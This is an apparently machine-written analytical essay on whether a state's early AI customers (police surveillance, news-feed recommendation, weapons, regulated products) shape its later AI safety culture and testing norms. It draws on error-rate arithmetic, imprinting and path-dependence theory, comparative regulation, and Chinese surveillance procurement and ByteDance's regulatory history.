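# How a state's early uses of AI shape its later safety culture and testing norms

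## What the question asks and how errors are counted

Artificial intelligence firms in China, the United States and Europe had different early customers, who feared different kinds of mistake. Police forces and online platforms bought much of the early work in China, while the military and online platforms bought much of it in the United States. In Europe, a good part of the demand came from industries that product law already governed, such as carmaking and medical devices. Developers and regulators in all three places now have to decide how much error to accept from far more general systems, how to test them and who should check the tests. The hypothesis is that the early customers still influence those decisions.

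The claim that a state's early uses of AI shape its later safety culture depends on three steps, and it fails if any one of them fails. First, an early application has to reward certain habits. For example, a police buyer who fears missing a suspect pays for software that flags people freely, and engineers learn to build it that way. Second, those habits have to settle in firms and agencies as test routines, purchasing rules and a shared sense of what counts as a serious failure. Third, the same organisations have to carry the habits over when they turn to general-purpose models. A police contract might shape a firm for two years but have no effect ten years later. Or the habit might survive in the camera division while a new team, hired from elsewhere, builds the language model.

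The influence of early uses could also persist at one level and not at another. A state can keep a priority in its laws that its regulators have dropped, a firm can depart from both, and an engineer can take a habit to a new employer in another country. Nuclear safety offers some evidence of this. *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998), guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how national culture can strengthen or weaken good safety practice. In its example, operators in a country where people accept large differences in status may follow rules strictly, which helps, but may also keep obeying an instruction after changed conditions have made it dangerous. The guidance also describes multinational operators with similar working habits in every country, and nuclear specialists whose shared technical culture may reduce their national differences. AI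 researchers also share a technical culture across borders, so the hypothesis is probably weakest in its purely national form.

### Safety culture and the documents around a model

The term "safety culture" comes from the inquiry into the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), written by an advisory group, gives the classic definition as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". More loosely, it means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger, regardless of its written rules. The group held that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. It also expected every organisation that read its description to reply, "But this is what we do already". Since attitudes are intangible, the group proposed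 looking for tangible signs of them.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes how the nuclear agency's inspectors visit a site, read its procedures and interview staff about their attitudes, their understanding of the risks and how resources are allocated. Researchers have argued for similar audits of AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors check whether a company looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident, as well as whether it has a policy.

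An evaluation norm is a shared expectation about what people test, when they test it, who does the testing and what result is good enough. It is narrower than a safety culture and easier to observe. A company can adopt a new norm in a month, but according to the nuclear agency, a culture changes gradually.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and requires a state department to reconsider the definition every year. The law also requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", more commonly called a safety framework, which is a policy that links levels of capability or risk to required safeguards. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report*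 (2025), more than double the number at the start of that year. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that xAI and Magic relied on numerical benchmarks far more heavily than most, and that Nvidia emphasized domain-specific risks. All three companies are American, so a shared national history cannot account for the differences between their frameworks.

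A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic issue them for their frontier models. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) counts 22 Meta system cards that explain how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see, with cards for generative features coming later. Meta evidently reused the format for its newer products, but it is much harder to tell whether any attitude to error carried over too.

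### One Chinese word for safety and security

English separates two ideas that Chinese usually puts in one word, *anquan* (安全). The IAEA's *Safety and security culture* defines safety as preventing accidents and security as preventing intentional harmful acts. TC260, the Chinese committee for cybersecurity standards, uses both English words in the opening lines of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) has an English title from its drafters that uses "security", but translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety" because they judged that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than sabotage.

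Zhao (2026), in *Not All anquan Is the Same*, argues that using the single word *anquan* for both safety and security causes a practical problem for engineers. Safety work concerns harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security work concerns harm that something in the surroundings may do to the system. Suppose a car's designers have dealt with every hazard they identified, and an attacker then installs an update that changes how the car perceives the road. The security failure invalidates the designers' safety argument. If the review file calls both safety and security *anquan*, the reader has to work out from context which claim failed and who was responsible for it. Zhao proposes a separate Chinese word, *anbao* (安保), for security. He argues only that Chinese engineers' vocabulary gives them no easy way to record the difference, not that they are unaware of it.

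Comparisons between countries can mistake a shared term for a shared concern. In December 2024, Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a pledge whose English version used the term "AI safety". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats the pledge as a case of imagined convergence with Western concerns. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a similar point in a podcast interview, Differentiated Understanding's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*. He says that "AI safety" in Washington usually refers to a particular community worried about catastrophic risk from very powerful systems, and that it is naive to read that meaning into every Chinese document that uses the term. He also sees a real increase in Chinese attention to such risks over the 18 months to two years before the interview. Counting how often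 "safety" appears in each country's documents is therefore almost useless as evidence, and readers have to look at which harms each document lists.

### How to count errors

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a police camera and the police want ten of them. The software scores how closely each face resembles those on a watchlist and raises an alert when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. At that threshold, the system catches 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

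- Of the 10 wanted people, it flags 9 and misses 1. The miss is a false negative.
- Of the other 99,990, it flags about 100. These are false positives.

The police get about 109 alerts, of which 9, or 8%, are correct. The camera has still classified 99.9% of passers-by correctly. A camera that never raised an alert would make only ten mistakes and score higher, at 99.99%, so overall accuracy is close to useless when what the camera is looking for is rare.

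The problem is the base rate, the share of wanted people in the crowd. If the police wanted 1,000 of the 100,000, the same camera at the same threshold would produce 900 hits and 99 false alarms, and 90% of its alerts would be right. In general, with base rate b, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, the share of alerts that are right is bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

If the threshold is lowered until the camera catches all ten suspects, and it then flags 1% of everyone else, false alarms rise from about 100 to about 1,000. Catching the tenth suspect therefore adds about 900 wrongful alerts. Engineering can't settle whether that is a good trade, because the answer depends on k, the ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm. If the chance that a person is wanted is p, ignoring them has an expected harm of pk and flagging them has an expected harm of 1 − p, so flagging makes sense when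 p is greater than 1/(1 + k). Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad (k = 1) would flag only people who are more likely than not to be wanted, while someone with a k of 900 would flag anyone whose chance is above roughly one in 900.

The first link of the chain is largely a claim about k. The customer sets k, often without writing it down, and engineers who have worked to the same ratio for years may stop noticing that anyone chose it. The area under the curve (AUC), a common summary score, covers performance across all thresholds and so leaves out this choice. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Unsafe at any AUC* that such scores describe a component, whereas accidents come from the whole arrangement of people, incentives and machines, sometimes with every component working as specified.

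Real cameras can do much better than the one in the example. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and reported a false-alert rate of 0.0003%, or ten people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. At that rate, scanning a crowd of 100,000 every day would produce about one false alarm every three days. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the deployments led to 962 arrests.

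The figures are still open to dispute. Eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, though the force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. If so, a "correct" alert shows only that the person was on the list, and the police decide who goes on it. The false-alert rate also does not count misses. A wanted person who walks past unflagged leaves no record, so a force that wants to estimate its misses has to send people the system should recognise past the cameras.

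### Who pays for a mistake

The same two errors have very different consequences in the four settings where AI industries got their start.

| Setting | False positive | False negative | Who notices | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | A passer-by loses time, or in a bad case their liberty | A wanted person walks on, and a later victim may pay | The person stopped, at once; for a miss, usually nobody | A street check, in minutes; an arrest, much more slowly |
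| Recommendation | A user sees a post they did not want | A user never sees one they would have valued | The firm, in click figures across many users | At the next refresh, unless the harm builds up slowly |
| Weapons | Friendly troops or civilians die | The people under protection die | Everyone nearby, at once | No |
| Regulated products | A device raises a needless alarm, or an assessor blocks a sound product | A device misses a danger, or an assessor approves a faulty product | The assessor before sale; users and doctors afterwards | The maker can recall the product, but the injury remains |

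False alerts in London did little harm because an officer decided whether to act on each one. The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reported that police did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged and spoke briefly to the other six. The same error rate could have done more harm if no officer had checked the alerts.

Mistakes are easy to tolerate in recommendation. A bad suggestion wastes a second of attention and the firm can correct it almost immediately, so releasing first and measuring afterwards is rational. But clicks capture only quick effects on the person clicking, so they miss harms that take a year to appear or that fall on someone who never used the product.

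The American Patriot air-defence system shows that a weapon can be right most of the time and still do serious harm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine incoming missiles, the same number of hits as the imaginary camera. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, one American and one British, killing three crew members. On those figures, 82% of the Patriot's hits were correct, compared with 8% of the camera's, but its errors did far more harm. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, largely blamed the difficulty of tracking a single missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft. That difficulty is another example of the base-rate problem. SpaceNews reported that the board also found that the system had too much autonomy and that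 its operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets.

The law tries to ensure that a laboratory or an assessor finds errors in regulated products before they are sold. Engineers in this tradition define safety as the absence of intolerable risk, not all risk. They measure risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, so somebody has to decide what is tolerable and defend the decision. Monitoring products already on the market is the fallback, and it works only if people take the reports seriously. Kroll and colleagues recall the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s while operators and regulators discounted the incidents. They also describe an American healthcare model that used past spending as a measure of medical need. Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Its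 developers had worried explicitly about bias and still missed this, and patients whom such a model passes over have no obvious way of finding out.

A single frontier model can make all these kinds of error. If it refuses a harmless chemistry question, the user loses a minute and asks again, as with a poor recommendation, but if it gives expert help to someone building a weapon, the harm is as irreversible as that of a missile strike. A habit that suited either setting alone could therefore go badly wrong with a frontier model, which is why the third link would matter if it held.

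### What would count as evidence

The best documentary evidence for the first link is tenders, contracts and scoring rules from the time that show which error the buyer penalised. A firm that sold the same software to two kinds of customer at different thresholds would be even better evidence, because the comparison would isolate the customer's influence. Later recollections are weaker, because people tend to see their past decisions as more logical than they were.

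Showing the second link requires evidence that a habit outlasts its cause, for example that a routine continues after the police contract ends or most of the staff leave. A published policy alone cannot show this, for the reason the nuclear advisers gave in 1991. Incident records, interviews and the treatment of employees who raise concerns come closer to showing it.

A case from aviation resembles the third link. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version had important differences, which nobody communicated to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Boeing had carried a judgement formed in one application into another where it no longer fitted. But Kroll and colleagues attribute this to business pressure, and a company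 in a hurry might have used any convenient evidence. The resemblance between the earlier practice and the later one therefore does not show that the first produced the second.

The useful comparison for frontier models is therefore between developers under the same law, some with a past in surveillance, defence or regulated products and some without. If a Chinese laboratory that never sold to the police tests its models the same way a former camera company does, then current regulation, or the laboratory's distance from the frontier, explains the practice better than a lasting effect of early uses of AI. Timing also matters, because a practice that begins only after a rule requires it is compliance. Comparing the three regions directly is much less informative, because there are only three and they differ in almost every respect.

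No published study appears to trace a set of habits through all three links, from a first customer to the testing of a frontier model. *Unsafe at any AUC* is fairly close in spirit because it traces disasters in several industries to incentives and organisational habits, but it does not compare firms or countries by their first customers. Existing research addresses one link at a time, and even strong evidence for the first does not establish the other two.

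## Theories of why early conditions might last, and rival explanations

No study has followed AI habits from a first customer to a frontier model, so the case for a lasting effect draws on older work in sociology, economics and political science. Researchers in those fields have found organisations and rules that kept early features long after circumstances changed, but they have also found good reasons to expect early features to fade.

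### Imprinting

In a 1965 essay, part of which reappeared as *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (1986), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe tries to explain why organisations founded in the same period often still resemble one another much later. He argues that founders can only use the social arrangements available to them, and that the basic structure then tends to stay, both because it works and because people come to treat it as the proper way of doing things. In the building trade, for example, specialised craftsmen, subcontractors and craft unions developed in European cities before the industrial revolution, once towns were dense enough, courts enforced contracts and wage workers could move between employers. Builders kept this arrangement partly because it suits building and partly out of tradition and vested interest.

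Stinchcombe's two reasons for persistence need to be distinguished in the case of AI. For example, a camera company that keeps a low alert threshold because it still sells to the police is serving its customer rather than following a tradition.

Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave imprinting its usual modern definition in a 2013 review, *Imprinting: Toward a Multilevel Theory*. Under this definition, an organisation, industry or person goes through a brief sensitive period when it is unusually open to outside influence and takes on features that reflect its surroundings. These features persist even when the surroundings later change significantly.

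AI could fail to meet any of these conditions. A laboratory founded in 2023 to build language models had its sensitive period that year, when it was surrounded by chatbot users and new regulations, not police tenders. Older firms may have had a second sensitive period, because the definition covers times of transition in general. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 was plausibly such a time for companies that had spent years on cameras or search. If so, the effects of the second period may have replaced those of the first.

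Some organizations keep features from their founding period for a very long time. Most American university fraternities date from three waves of founding, in the 1840s, the late 1860s and the first two decades of the twentieth century, and their features still reflect the wave they came from. Black, Catholic and Jewish students founded many of the last group, which kept an emphasis on opposing discrimination. A series of studies by James Baron, Diane Burton and Michael Hannan recorded how the founders of Silicon Valley start-ups thought a firm should run, along with their first decisions, and then tracked the companies. The founders' choices continued to affect a wide range of outcomes even after the founders had left, though this is evidence about the influence of founders, not customers.

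It is less clear how a founder's imprint passes to an organisation. *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting* (Becker, 2025) describes knowledge of the process as still limited. *Imprinting beyond the founding phase* (De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips) studies a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it, and treats an imprint as developing over time. This makes the hypothesis about AI harder to test. Researchers could overlook a real influence if they look for an exact copy of police-camera practice in a language-model team, but they will always find an influence if they accept any loose resemblance.

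### Path dependence

Path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, may explain why the pattern that imprinting describes persists.

The standard example is the typewriter keyboard, whose history *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) uses to show how a small early lead can become permanent. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 machines with his QWERTY layout, and rivals were selling designs that avoided the jamming altogether. Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its developers adapted it to Remington's QWERTY machines. Typists learned QWERTY because employers owned those machines, which gave employers a reason to buy more of them. Manufacturers could change their keys more easily than trained typists could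 retrain, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY too.

In the 1940s, US Navy experiments indicated that retraining typists on a faster keyboard layout would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. Ordinary employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could then take the skill to another firm.

If AI resembles typewriting, the software is easier to change than people's training and expectations. An engineer can rewrite a test script in an afternoon, but it takes much longer to change what several hundred reviewers have learned to mark as harmful, or what an outside assessor expects to find in a file.

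*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) uses an urn to explain why early events matter so much. The urn holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the chance that red ends up in the majority rises from 50% to 75%. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing one more red raises the chance from 50% to only about 54%, roughly a sixth of the effect of the first draw.

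This urn can end up with any mixture of colours. In David's version, where a lead brings ever-growing advantages, one colour eventually takes over almost completely. If AI followed the simple urn, an industry could keep a blend of habits from police, platform and other work, but under David's version one of them would become dominant. Arthur (1989) used a similar model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* to show that an economy can get stuck with a technology that is not the most efficient, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily dislodge it.

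Pierson takes from Arthur four conditions that produce this kind of self-reinforcement. All of them have plausible counterparts in AI testing:

- **Set-up costs.** A company that has already paid for a large collection of labelled forbidden images can check its next product against it for very little.
- **Learning.** Staff get better at the kind of test they run most often, and training new people in another kind takes time.
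- **Coordination.** Shared test data lets firms compare scores, and an agency can reuse rules that another agency has already written. Railways show how strong this can be. According to the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, new lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, even when engineers favoured a different one.
- **Expectations.** Firms adopt the standard they expect others to adopt, which helps to make the expectation come true.

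Pierson thinks "sunk cost", the common name for the first of these, is an unfortunate term, because economists use it for money that is gone and should not affect any current choice. A firm stays on its path because the old investment still brings returns. Suppose an existing test suite costs nothing more to keep, while a better one would cost 10 units to build and then bring 2 units of extra benefit with every model tested. The better suite pays for itself after five models, so a manager who expects to test only three before the product changes will sensibly keep the old one, whatever it originally cost.

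Critics doubt that markets often stay on bad paths. Pierson discusses an objection by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who argue that only avoidable mistakes are worth worrying about. They say markets usually avoid these, because an investor who spots the better option can profit from backing it. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, disputes the keyboard story itself. He finds that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as AZERTY and QWERTZ, were highly efficient solutions to their users' needs and technical problems. David admitted that his keyboard story could not establish how common lock-in is.

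Pierson argues that the market argument has some force for firms but much less for public institutions. Nobody can patent a better design for a regulator, and an agency that performs badly rarely loses the people it serves to a rival. Politicians have short time horizons, political institutions are usually designed to make change difficult, and results are so hard to measure that mistakes often go uncorrected. He cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). Of 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades and ten were still above it at the end of the 1990s. These associations were impressively durable, but an association can survive for a century and still completely change how it works.

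If Pierson is right, the effects of early AI uses should last longest in purchasing rules, standards committees and agencies. They should fade sooner in laboratories, which have competitors and can measure at least some of their results.

Pierson also insists on a narrow definition of path dependence, in which each step makes further steps in the same direction more likely. An early use can matter by provoking a reaction, as when a scandal over police cameras leads a legislature to restrict them, but that is not path dependence in his sense. If both continuity and backlash count as support for a hypothesis, it cannot be proved wrong, so anyone who wants to test it has to say in advance which of the two they expect.

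### National styles of regulation

Political scientists have found that countries can regulate the same danger in very different ways. David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986) compared environmental policy in Britain and the United States, and Kagan's *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue?* (1988) reviewed its findings. American law set detailed national limits and fixed deadlines, with penalties of up to $25,000 for each day of excess emissions. Companies and campaigners regularly fought over the rules in court. British statutes were short and broadly worded, and inspectors negotiated "presumptive limits" privately with industry and almost never prosecuted.

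Vogel nevertheless found no clear evidence that either the United States or Britain had protected its environment better. American agencies often could not enforce their strictest rules and granted extensions and exceptions, so in practice American regulation was closer to Britain's than the statutes suggest. Differences in states' formal AI requirements may likewise not reflect differences in safety.

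*Regulatory Encounters*, by Kagan and Axelrad, collects ten case studies, each of a multinational company doing similar business in the United States and at least one other rich democracy. Because the company and the activity stayed the same, differences in its experience more plausibly came from the legal system. With some exceptions, the American operations faced much higher costs and delays. The public often seemed to get no extra protection in return, though Kagan is more tentative about that. The method would suit AI well, since a study could follow one developer as it released the same model under several legal systems.

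A country's reputation for strict regulation can evidently change within a few decades. Melnick (1986), in *Exceptional Regulation*, reported that recent studies had found American regulation far more stringent and adversarial than Western Europe's, but few people would describe AI law that way today. Procedure may be more durable. Kagan considers methods of adjudication and the relations between agencies and firms particularly resistant to international harmonisation. Lahusen (2000), in *The Good Government*, similarly argues that Britain, France, Germany and the United States each organised cooperation between state and society in their own way, even as cooperative methods became more common in environmental regulation.

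Sheila Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares the politics of biotechnology in Britain, Germany and the United States. She uses the term "civic epistemology" for the established ways a society tests expert claims before relying on them. In her account, Americans tend to trust claims that have survived open challenge and are backed by numbers. The British put more weight on experienced people with a record of public service, and Germans on bodies that represent all the relevant points of view. The same safety test could therefore convince one public but not another.

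This work supports the idea that institutions last, but it raises a problem for the claim about early uses of AI. Vogel traces the British style of regulation to relations between industrialists and civil servants that go back to the nineteenth century. If American disputes over AI end up in court while British ones end in a quiet meeting, the first buyers of AI did not cause the difference. An old regulatory style could explain both a country's early uses of AI and its later testing norms. A country with strong product law would produce AI firms that serve regulated industries and, years later, regulators who want to assess frontier models as products, even if the firms never influenced the regulators.

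### Why organisations grow alike

Most of these theories explain lasting differences. *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of a 1983 article) instead addresses why organisations become so similar. DiMaggio and Powell argue that once organisations form a recognisable field, people who try to change their own organisation make it more like the others.

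"The Iron Cage Revisited", by DiMaggio and Powell, identifies three pressures that make organisations more alike. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from others an organisation depends on. California's requirement that large developers publish a safety framework is an example. Mimetic pressure is the temptation to copy others when nobody knows what works. A company that doesn't know how to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon will probably start from what a leading laboratory has published. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share training and contacts. AI researchers, for example, read the same papers, attend the same conferences and change employers often.

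Frontier AI has vague goals and much technical uncertainty, and DiMaggio and Powell link both to growing similarity among organizations. The number of companies with safety frameworks doubled during 2025, as their theory would predict.

It is less clear that practice has become similar too. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures to look legitimate while the daily work goes on much as before. Two developers could publish nearly identical frameworks and still disagree about whether to delay a release when a test result is ambiguous. The theory also doesn't specify which organisations belong to the same field. If Chinese laboratories mainly watch one another and answer to the same officials, imitation will make them more alike but could leave them quite different from American laboratories.

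### Explanations from present conditions

Present-day regulation is the simplest rival explanation, since a company may run a test only because the law requires it. Current laws would then explain the differences between countries, and early uses of AI, such as camera purchases in 2015, would not be needed to explain them. But early uses may have shaped those laws. If officials adapted their rules for chatbots from older rules for online platforms, the early use affected testing through regulation. To distinguish these explanations, it would help to know whether developers run tests that no law requires, and how quickly they stop testing when a requirement ends.

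Competition and scarce computing power could also produce national differences. Serious testing uses chips and skilled people that a laboratory could otherwise put into training, and a company that fears losing a race has a reason to shorten its testing. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so a Chinese laboratory may test less simply because it has fewer chips to spare. A developer some way behind the frontier can also argue that its model adds little danger when more capable ones are already available. If this explanation is right, a laboratory that caught up or obtained more chips would test more, regardless of its history.

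Testing norms may also depend on whether a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and correct a mistake within hours, much as a platform corrects a bad recommendation. Once the weights are public, the company cannot recall them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A developer might respond by testing much more before release, or might decide that safety is now the job of whoever puts the model into a product. Either response would be a result of the method of release. Because open release is common among Chinese developers, its effects are easy to mistake for something about China.

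Founders' beliefs may be the most serious rival explanation within the United States. The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, writers and donors who worried about catastrophic risks from advanced AI well before commercial chatbots existed. Its ideas influenced some of the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, and a group who left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. These laboratories may well have tested for catastrophic misuse because their founders feared it, and early defence contracts elsewhere in the industry may have played no part.

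This explanation is also a form of imprinting, but the source is the founders rather than the customers. The Silicon Valley studies support it better than they support the claim about customers, because they measured founders. Founders' beliefs can also determine who the customers are. An entrepreneur who is relaxed about false alarms may be more willing to sell to the police, in which case both the contract and the later testing habits reflect the same attitude.

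### What each account predicts

The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different patterns. The table shows what to expect if each were the main cause.

| Account | Differences between countries | Differences between firms in one country | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprinting by first customers | Large where first customers differed | Large between former police or defence suppliers and firms without that past | Slow; the habit outlasts the contract |
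| Path dependence | Large, especially in public rules | Small where firms share data, staff and rules | Slow, until switching becomes cheap |
| National regulatory style | Large in procedure, possibly small in results | Small | Decades |
| Institutional convergence | Shrinking if firms belong to one international field | Shrinking | A few years |
| Present-day regulation | Large, and close to the text of each law | Small for products the law covers | Around the date a rule takes effect |
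| Competition and computing power | In line with access to chips and distance from the frontier | Large between rich and poor laboratories | Months |
| Open release of weights | Small between developers that release in the same way | Large between open and closed developers | With the next release |
| Founders' beliefs | Dependent on where like-minded founders gather | Large, even between firms with the same customers | Slow; may outlast the founders |

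The column on countries is the least useful for telling the accounts apart, because so many of them predict large differences. If a researcher ranked China, the United States and Europe by how readily their developers accept false positives, the ranking might match the one predicted from their early uses of AI. But there are only six possible rankings, so a random guess would match one time in six. Access to chips or the independence of the courts might also predict the same ranking, and three cases could not show which factor was responsible. Researchers could learn how much the first draw matters in Pierson's urn by repeating the process with 100 urns, but they cannot rerun a country's history.

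Comparing firms provides more cases than comparing countries. If five of a country's ten developers had once sold to the police, and those same five over-flagged the most, the probability of that match by chance would be 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to choose five firms from ten. This calculation assumes that the firms are independent, which is false if they copy one another. It also can't rule out that founders already inclined to over-flag were the ones who sought police work. Adding countries would help too, if they combined early uses of AI with other conditions in unusual ways. A country whose AI industry began with police contracts but whose product law resembled Europe's would be more informative than another that matched China or the United States in every respect.

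## China: from police cameras and news feeds to rules for generative AI

Two kinds of business paid for much of China's AI in the 2010s. Local authorities bought software that recognised faces, vehicles and voices, and internet companies used recommendation algorithms to choose what hundreds of millions of people saw on their phones. The state became a demanding regulator of these news feeds, and the rules that Chinese developers of generative AI now follow come mainly from that regulation. Police cameras have had little visible influence on them.

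### What the police asked for

The main suppliers had different backgrounds. Fortune's *In China, Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (2018) reported that SenseTime began as a university research project in Hong Kong, and judged that its face-recognition systems and those of another start-up, Megvii, were probably the most powerful in the world. Hikvision was a partly state-owned camera manufacturer. iFlytek, a speech-technology company, worked with the police on identifying particular voices in phone calls, but the public record of this work is much thinner than that of camera purchases.

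Chinese authorities advertise many of their purchases so that companies can bid for them. ChinaFile, an online magazine, analysed about 76,000 procurement notices for surveillance and related documents from 2004 to May 2020. The phrase "human face" appeared in one of the contract awards it studied from 2009, about 350 from 2018 and 470 from 2019. In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the national total, bought surveillance equipment of some kind.

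Some of these documents show how buyers thought about errors. Police in Luchuan county wanted software that could detect wigs and fake moustaches and raise a different alarm for each of up to five blacklists. A Party commission in the Xiaoshan district of Hangzhou bought a system with room for 999 blacklists, each with its own alarm threshold. The buyer could therefore choose a different k (the ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm) for every list. This fits poorly with the idea that engineers learned from police work to flag people freely, because the supplier in this case had to make the thresholds adjustable and let the buyer set them.

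Other buyers were willing to accept many false positives. Officials in Shishan township wanted cameras that recorded number plates from elsewhere, because they considered some vehicles entering the city for the first time "relatively suspicious". Two counties in Gansu province wanted a daily risk score for every person on camera, based on behaviour such as a first visit to an area. Almost everyone who visits a town for the first time is harmless, so alarms triggered by first visits will nearly always be false, however well the cameras work.

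Some tenders asked for software that could tell whether a passer-by was Uyghur, a member of a mostly Muslim minority that the government has interned on a massive scale. The main harm came from this purpose rather than from technical error, and a more accurate version would only make things worse for the people it identified. In a submission to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, Healy (2021) found that such requirements were common even outside Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. Reuters reviewed 50 tenders for software that compiles a file on each person, and nine mentioned identifying Uyghurs, according to BusinessWorld. IPVM, which researches video surveillance, listed SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision among the companies that had developed such software.

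The suppliers also helped shape what the police asked for. Hikvision and two other camera makers helped write a 2017 surveillance standard that included a field for ethnicity, according to Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu*. If companies wrote part of the specification, their habits cannot have come only from the police.

When buyers set a performance requirement, they often stated it as a recognition rate. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* describes a notice from Liaoning province for equipment that could identify more than a hundred makes of car with 97% certainty by day and 93% at night. The Ministry of Public Security wanted its national face database to find a match within three seconds with an accuracy above 88%, according to Biometric Update's *China developing huge facial recognition database to identify citizens*.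 A system could meet that target and still fail in almost 120 of every 1,000 searches, whether by finding nobody or by finding the wrong person. None of the specifications ChinaFile quotes sets a limit on wrongful stops.

A person whom the software misidentified had little practical recourse. Some buyers wanted to conceal their equipment, and many people did not know how closely the authorities could watch them. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told ChinaFile that finding proof that these systems had led to a particular arrest was like looking for a needle in the sea. People can't appeal against an alert they never hear about, or report the mistake to the supplier. London's police, by contrast, published a count of their false alerts, which critics could then debate.

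This evidence for the first link, from an early customer to a developer's habits, has serious gaps. Procurement notices are partly wish lists, and they do not show how officers used the equipment. Contracts usually went to third parties, who bought from the manufacturers, so engineers at SenseTime or Hikvision may have learned only secondhand what the police wanted. Police purchasing was also spread across many bodies. ChinaFile counted more than 8,500 of them in roughly 22,000 contract awards. The notices show that many officials tolerated false alarms, but not that the companies came to share this attitude.

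### ByteDance and the missing editor

The news feed was built on a very different idea of error, in which a vulgar story was a success if people read it. ByteDance launched Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") in 2012, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. Its algorithm showed readers more of what they seemed to like. Meng and Dai report in *China's king of titillating content Jinri Toutiao issues apology* that when investors asked the founder, Zhang Yiming, why there was so much gossip and so many off-colour jokes, he said that viewership fell sharply in internal tests whenever the app served more serious material.

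*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows what happened next through state media and official documents. In December 2016 Zhang told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform that should not teach its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied within the month that algorithms made editors-in-chief even more necessary. In September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, and in December officials in Beijing summoned Toutiao's managers. The company replaced its channel for social news with one that promoted the Party's account of events. Lai (2018) reported that it also planned to hire 2,000 people to monitor content, with priority for Party members.

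Despite these concessions, the authorities ordered app stores in April 2018 to remove Toutiao and three other apps for up to three weeks, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018). The media regulator then permanently closed ByteDance's joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi, which had 17 million users. Zhang apologised the next day. Caixin Global's *Regulator Finds Nothing to Laugh About With Joke-Sharing App* (2018) quotes his admission that the company had expanded but "lagged behind in building up a filtering system". In the full letter, translated by China Media Project, he promised to correct the deficiencies of machine review, give more responsibility to an editor-in-chief and increase the number of reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

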